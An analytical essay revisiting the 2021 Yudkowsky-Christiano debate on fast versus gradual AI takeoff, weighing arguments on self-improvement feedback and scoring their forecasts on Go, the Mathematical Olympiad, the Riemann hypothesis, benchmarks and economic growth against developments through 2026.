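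*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history doesn't justify rejecting evolution as evidence altogether. The same standard would rule out most historical comparisons, because some mechanism almost always doesn't carry over. This is a fair criticism of the "no evidence" in Pope's title, but his argument still greatly reduces the weight of the human example if retained learning caused most of the jump.

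Pope's contrast with other animals is also too sharp. Young songbirds learn songs from adults, and young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching. Humans seem special because each generation adds to what it inherits, and something must have made that possible. If it was a modest change in the brain, Yudkowsky can argue that this change was the threshold and that culture was its first large product. The tests on toddlers and apes described earlier fit a narrower change, a talent for learning from others, which AI wouldn't need to acquire in the same way.

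Archaeology suggests that cumulative culture is old. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault compared the complexity of stone toolmaking at sites spanning 3.3 million years. They concluded that culture began to accumulate around 600,000 years ago, when toolmaking became clearly more complex than anything apes or untrained modern people manage. That is about nine-tenths of the way from our split with chimpanzees to the present. Culture that stone tools don't record, such as wooden tools or spoken knowledge, could have accumulated earlier. If the date is roughly right, hominids had cumulative culture for more than half a million years before the first cities. Ngo's cultural shift may therefore have been much less sharp than he assumed, which weakens it as an explanation of a sudden jump.

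### Investment

Yudkowsky used his cheetah comparison to argue that people might invest in the wrong kind of AI until very late, just as an investor in speed would have passed over early humans. On 4 November, in Christiano and Yudkowsky, he imagined giving evolution a modern manager's ability to copy competitors and invest in predictable returns. He argued that the owner of "Cheetahs Inc." would still have envied falcons, not humans.

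In Christiano's reading of the analogy, evolution's work on cheetahs corresponds to engineers making more profitable robots, and its work on hominids corresponds to researchers building general AI. Robot makers ignore the early general systems because those systems make bad robots. Eventually one of them builds better robots than the engineers can, just as humans eventually built cars. Yudkowsky accepted all of this.

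But Christiano thought the analogy left out the most important use of AI. Engineers are already trying to design better robots, and a mediocre general AI could help them long before it made a good robot itself. It could also help with AI research. Nothing comparable happened in evolution, because early humans could not help natural selection design cheetahs. Christiano pointed out that humans are very good at breeding animals. If natural selection were a person who could use human intelligence, the puzzle would be why she didn't use it to improve her breeding programme, not why she didn't build a car with it.

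Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to replace humans at designing robots would mean the world was about to end, or already had. He also doubted that money spent on factory robots would advance the branch of AI that leads to generality. Christiano thought robotics and that branch were much closer together, because similar brains would be good at both research and controlling a body. He predicted that a human brain adapted to an elephant's body would beat ordinary elephants without using tools. Yudkowsky found this view strange and wondered whether it was a crux of their disagreement.

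I think Christiano has the stronger argument here. The cheetah story shows that investors can overlook a general technology while it is bad at their particular task, but not that they would overlook one that speeds up research. Research is among the first things AI companies would want to automate. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires that AI contribute almost nothing to research until it is nearly able to do all of it.

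Yudkowsky made a better argument on 15 September, when he noted that the Wright Flyer and the first atomic pile were odd prototypes at the edge of much larger fields. He argued that the decisive AI system could likewise come from a neglected area, even if trillions of dollars went into the rest of the field. Christiano agreed that his own view depended on this not happening, and he expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021.

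A commenter on the November transcript asked how Christiano decided what counts as a crowded field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but the broader field of flight already included balloons and airships. After any surprise, someone can define the field narrowly enough to call it uncrowded. Christiano replied that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, as solar power and early cars did, and attracts investment well before it overtakes. Observers can then track both technologies before the new one pulls ahead, which makes his view easier to test, provided that the new technology's early versions are public.

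### Feedback

Even if AI improves smoothly, the results could be abrupt if it starts to improve itself. Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it, and Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear pile. The table shows how many neutrons there would be for each one at the start if every generation were 0.999 or 1.001 times the size of the last.

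| Generations | Factor of 0.999 | Factor of 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | about 21,900 |

After 10,000 generations, a difference of 0.002 in the factor has become a ratio of nearly 500 million.

The example leaves out how long the explosion takes, which also depends on the length of each generation. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, doubling takes 0.7 seconds. If a generation is instead a month of AI research, the same doubling takes 58 years. For a fast takeoff, AI must either go well past the threshold quickly or have very short research cycles.

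Yudkowsky also took a timescale from human history. In about 10,000 years, people went from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to build AI. He thought the equivalent in AI development would be about a month. That figure follows if roughly six million years of hominid evolution correspond to 50 years of AI research, but nothing in the argument supports that correspondence.

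Christiano's alternative was a crossover model, in which AI overtakes human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If it were already much faster, it should have overtaken them sooner. In its simplest form, let *a* be the quality of AI, *h* the progress that humans contribute each year and *ra* the progress that AI contributes:

d*a*/d*t* = *h* + *ra*

At first *a* is small and nearly all progress comes from humans. AI contributes as much as humans when *ra* = *h*, and total progress is then twice as fast as with humans alone. The rate of progress never jumps, even though its source changes completely from humans to AI.

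Christiano expected growth to accelerate more than this equation allows. On 21 September, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he sketched a case in which AI output doubles every year while humans do the research, then in six months once AI takes over, then in three. He considered this case rather unlikely, because he expected humans and AI together to outperform AI alone. But if the doubling time kept halving without limit, all the remaining doublings would fit into one year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. Christiano's model therefore allows extremely fast growth at the end, but rules out growth that nobody could have predicted from the preceding years.

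The halving also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research. If each one takes 1.5 times as much work as the last while AI's research speed doubles, each doubling takes only a quarter less time than the one before, and the whole series takes 24 months. If each takes more than twice as much work as the last, progress slows down, so the crossover model has a critical value, as the reactor does. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this balance in their 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and judged acceleration plausible. A common counterargument is that AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which doesn't double just because the number of AI researchers does.

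Yudkowsky doubted that a single "speed of progress" meant much, and asked when hominid intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He thought a critical part of the human jump came when hominids began to increase their own food supply and no longer depended on what the savanna provided. Christiano saw a more gradual acceleration, in which brains were changing quickly by millions of years ago, culture was changing quickly by hundreds of thousands of years ago, and culture was changing much faster by tens of thousands of years ago.

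Cotra stated the disagreement most clearly by asking how long a given AI would take to foom without human help. The time is infinite for a system that could never do it, but at some point it becomes finite. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected it to fall straight to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to start large and keep shrinking. Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 would foom even with about a billion times longer to think. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would just keep producing text, but thought the minimum level needed to start fooming was probably not hard to reach.

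Christiano guessed that once the time an AI would need to foom became finite, it would halve about every year. At that rate, getting from an AI that fooms in two years to one that fooms in two hours would take about 13 years, because two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours. The slower system would have finished long before the faster one existed. For the two-hour system to exist before the slower one finished, the time would have to halve about every eight weeks or skip most of the range.

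Yudkowsky expected something like the second possibility. In November he said the dangerous innovation would probably turn some necessary step from impossible into merely expensive. In a story he was drafting, a technique that looks like a 20% improvement also happens to let an AI keep learning as it acts. A benchmark could measure the 20% improvement without detecting this new ability. This is a coherent way for the time to fall from infinity to a small number, but he gave no independent reason to think the missing step would be the last one AI needed.

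Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues in his 2025 "Foom and Doom" posts that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers have yet to discover, and that today's language models work differently. People with essentially the same brains as their ancestors 100,000 years ago invented science and industry, so one algorithm can evidently produce a wide range of abilities. Byrnes expects that once somebody finds the cortex's algorithm, a small team with modest hardware will get from unimpressive results to superintelligence with little further research.

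Byrnes's scenario is probably the best current case for Yudkowsky's side, because it explains both why the decisive work could remain obscure and why so little would be left to do afterwards. But human brains took a very long time to evolve, and we can't infer from the power of their learning algorithm how much engineering it would take to make a new version work. The scenario also depends on the discovery coming before existing AI has automated most AI research. If it came later, the new algorithm would have to outpace a field that was already improving very quickly, and its arrival would look less like the human jump.

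## The predictions each side made about AI and how they fared

The participants spent much of September 2021 looking for a bet that would separate their views, and mostly failed. On 22 September Rohin Shah explained that Yudkowsky and Christiano both trust ordinary trends until they have a reason not to, so they agree about nearly everything that happens before general intelligence suddenly emerges in Yudkowsky's account. By then it may be too late to collect on a bet. Earlier events can provide evidence for one side, but it is seldom strong.

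On 4 November, Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's median forecast was yes, and Yudkowsky also thought the technology was within reach. Chatbots could do this by 2024, but because both men had thought it achievable, the result isn't evidence for either side's view of takeoff.

Cotra suggested choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would beat their trend. Yudkowsky liked the idea but expected that he and Christiano would look up the same data and name the same number. He also thought that even a world with sudden jumps would look dull most of the time, so Christiano would gain a little credit in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

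### Go and Atari

Yudkowsky's favourite recent surprise was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On 21 September Christiano estimated how far DeepMind had departed from the trend. By DeepMind's ratings, the later AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of trend. Part of the gain came from extra hardware, and ratings from self-play tend to be inflated. Christiano's best guess was about ten years ahead, up from the five or six he had first suggested.

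That is a big jump. Christiano argued that hardly anyone had been spending money on Go, and that jumps get rarer as the stakes rise. He granted that if AI research itself improved the way Go programs had, takeoff would be extremely fast. Yudkowsky objected that the result seemed to fit a trend only in hindsight, since skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance against Lee. But Shulman had bet on AlphaGo at the time, partly because of the trend.

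Yudkowsky's next example, EfficientZero, held up less well. It learned to play Atari games from about two hours of experience, and on 3 November he wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. He had thought the gain in efficiency was tenfold to a hundredfold. The writer Gwern Branwen put it at about fourfold, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of fourfold and twofold. DeepMind published similar results within days, so it had not fallen behind a small team. Yudkowsky agreed on 5 November that a fourfold gain over two years was normal, and on 26 November he conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point".

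### What language models would learn to do

In September 2021 Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as noticeable evidence for Christiano's view and said he wouldn't be terribly surprised if GPT-4 hit its predicted benchmark scores without seeming much smarter in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep tracking the benchmarks. He was right. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, few users had trouble telling it from GPT-3.

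Yudkowsky made his boldest forecast in his exchange with Ngo. He suspected that gradient descent without much general intelligence would stop improving at science somewhere below the level of a "village idiot". Ngo called this a strong prediction. Yudkowsky also thought it very unlikely that a GPT-5 with the same architecture as GPT-3, but more layers and more training, would write correct scientific papers. If an AI did manage it, he said, it had probably learned something deep.

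The clearest evidence so far comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, though it withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. A village idiot could not have written these manuscripts, but Yudkowsky had agreed with Ngo that mathematics was probably shallower than science, so he could accept this result and still deny that the model can do what a good experimental scientist does.

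Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what it would take to get beyond GPT-3. On 21 September Yudkowsky said that if GPT-style systems stalled and needed a new architecture, this would favour his view that humans differ in kind from the last common ancestor. Christiano objected that every model needs some changes as it grows. He expected more layers, and perhaps a different training objective, to be enough, and said he didn't feel that GPT-3 lacked any "core of generality".

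Yudkowsky and Christiano can both claim to have been right, because they never agreed on a definition that would decide between them. Today's leading models still use versions of the transformer, and developers have kept making them larger. But one of the possible innovations Christiano listed for Yudkowsky to grade was letting a network take random internal steps and then reinforcing the useful ones, and Yudkowsky said it sounded like a large change. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model trained in roughly this way, by rewarding written reasoning that reaches correct answers. Yudkowsky could call that the missing innovation, while Christiano could call it a new training objective.

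### Whether progress has had kinks

Shulman offered a better test on 21 September. He said that huge kinks in the performance curves for programming or for the Putnam, a hard American mathematics contest for undergraduates, would show that Yudkowsky's view was right. The kinks would have to come from one local discovery with a much bigger effect than the transformer, not from more spending. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely if his view was right, though he didn't predict them for the next three years.

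The sharp rise in scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, could have come from steady improvement rather than a kink in progress. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's report that month. Scores limited to between 0 and 100% nearly always rise fastest in the middle of the range. If the odds of solving a problem had grown at a constant rate over those 14 months, the score would have reached about 22% after a quarter of the time, 59% at the halfway point and 88% after three quarters.

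The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate, much less than AlphaZero's ten years, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days. However, an index can miss a change in something its benchmarks don't measure.

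Yudkowsky better predicted where progress would come from. On 21 September he guessed that doubling the available hardware would bring AI forward by perhaps three months, because software was improving so fast. Christiano guessed about a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient every year, doubling in efficiency every 4.6 months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

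This makes "just add more computing power" a poor summary of the past few years. Many improvements to algorithms can still add up to smooth rather than abrupt progress, and the Epoch index suggests that they have.

### The Olympiad bet

The one formal contest between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem competition for school students. In November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky put his own probability at 16% or more, though he had not looked into it closely. Christiano studied past papers and settled on an 8% chance of a gold at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance of an AI solving an Olympiad's hardest problem.

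*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky for reputation instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8% (log₂ of 16/8). If none did, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit (log₂ of 92/84). Someone who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano in the first case, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky in the second. One commenter thought this was far too much to read into a question neither man had studied carefully, and Christiano largely agreed.

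In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score, but they took up to three days on a problem. A year later both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores within the contest's time limits, each by solving five of six problems. Yudkowsky therefore won in substance, but it is less clear whether he won on the exact terms, which followed the rules of an existing challenge and required an AI built before the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had already noted confusion between that condition and the looser "end of 2025" wording used earlier in the discussion. Neither man appears to have announced a settlement.

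Christiano's other forecast, about the hardest problem, held up. The bet's rules normally counted number 6 as the hardest, and both gold-level systems failed to solve it in 2025. DeepMind's system solved number 6 in 2024, but that year number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra, so the rules counted number 3 instead, which the system failed to solve.

Christiano underestimated how soon AI would get good at mathematics, but AI progressed from a silver in 2024 to a gold in 2025, so the gold should not be treated as evidence of a threshold. A commenter thought most people in deep learning would have given a probability even higher than 16%, and Christiano admitted he was uneasy that his own position was the more unusual one. He had written in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

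### The Riemann hypothesis

On 22 September 2021 Yudkowsky proposed another possible sign that his view was right: a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproved since 1859, before AI had noticeably sped up the economy. Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world economic growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would bring such growth before the world ended, but he worried that 7% was a low bar and wasn't ready to bet against it even at 80%. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65% if AI took a long time, and 40% if the end came within five years.

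The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived five years and two months later, when world economic growth was far below 7%. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had found the proof, and that two organisations connected with the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day. Scored like the Olympiad bet, this gives Yudkowsky between a quarter of a bit and one bit. Alpöge guided the search, so a strict judge might not call the proof automated.

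The result is again less sudden than it sounds. A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) had covered an AI proof of a weaker statement. Two days after Yudkowsky proposed the test, Christiano had said that a proof wouldn't surprise him much, because he didn't know where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI could do. Yudkowsky had worried that techniques still far from general AI might solve the problem.

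### Investment and economic output

Christiano expected AI to become an enormous industry well before it became overwhelming. On 21 September he guessed that building transformative AI would cost around $10 trillion in total, including chips and data centres. Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on a single project would start to look a little like the world Christiano expected, and that spending $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times more likely in that world than in the one he expected himself.

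Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic alone had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is already well past Yudkowsky's lower mark if a project means a whole company, but not if it means a single model. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A run of that size would cost about $140 million, at $2 an hour for a chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Far more of the money is going into research and running models for customers than into any one training run.

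Christiano expected coding assistants to improve smoothly and become valuable along the way. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its assistant Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its public launch. The company's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier, according to the same Fortune report. This is evidence against AI staying commercially marginal until the end, but Yudkowsky's model allowed for large profits. He doubted that they would show up in the wider economy, and said that even ten times as many programmers might not raise world output much.

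Yudkowsky's forecast that output would stay near trend until very late has held so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Christiano's forecast hasn't failed either. He predicted that world output would double over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. He never said that such growth would start by 2026. In 2022 he offered a related bet, at only a little over 25%, that growth would exceed 10% for four consecutive years before 2045. The outcome will favour Yudkowsky only if very powerful AI arrives while growth is still ordinary. Christiano had allowed for that too, in a comment on the November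 transcript, where he gave a probability of about 30% to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and 10 to 20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined.

AI's effect on AI research may show up before its effect on output. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported that month that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

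Both statements can be true if AI is doing a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, so that overall progress stays steady. This is roughly the early stage of Christiano's crossover model, in which AI gradually takes over from human researchers. It also fits Yudkowsky's description of a period when humans still drive progress.

### Are today's models general?

Yudkowsky's thesis now faces a problem whether or not today's models are general in his sense. If they are, generality arrived over the six years since GPT-3, through a series of models that researchers could measure and companies could sell, which is much closer to what Christiano described. If they aren't, then AI without generality can write most of a leading lab's code and help prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is far more than Yudkowsky expected in 2021.

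Yudkowsky's best reply to the first half is that the core may have started working recently, perhaps when developers began to train models to reason. That would fit the delay he described in November 2021. On 21 September he had said he could imagine a very weird period, lasting three months or two years, with "strange half-genius systems running around", which describes 2026 rather well. But if the core takes years to build up, people get the years of warning that Christiano predicted, and the thesis differs much less in practice from Christiano's.

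Yudkowsky's position is easier to defend on the second half. Today's models were trained on far more text than any person could read and can check millions of attempts, so they may achieve a lot without thinking deeply. In his exchange with Ngo, he imagined a scientist that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He couldn't rule out such a scientist but would have been surprised by one. The Riemann proof looks a little like the work of such a scientist. It has 17 million lines of code, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge gave up on a readable version after more than 250,000 pages. But length is weak evidence of shallow thinking, because formal proofs spell out steps that mathematicians skip. Alpöge also credited Claude with a crucial suggestion, which may be a sign of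 deeper thinking.

Yudkowsky can also point to what models still do badly. In 2025 he and Soares suggested that the remaining threshold might be a fix for poor long-term memory, which resembles the ability to keep learning in his 2021 story. If somebody finds such a fix and capabilities then jump by several years' worth of progress at once, he will have been right about the most important thing. But this claim is narrower than his 2021 one, in which the missing piece was supposed to separate shallow imitation from real science. Since systems already do research, the missing piece would now have to be what lets them do it without us.
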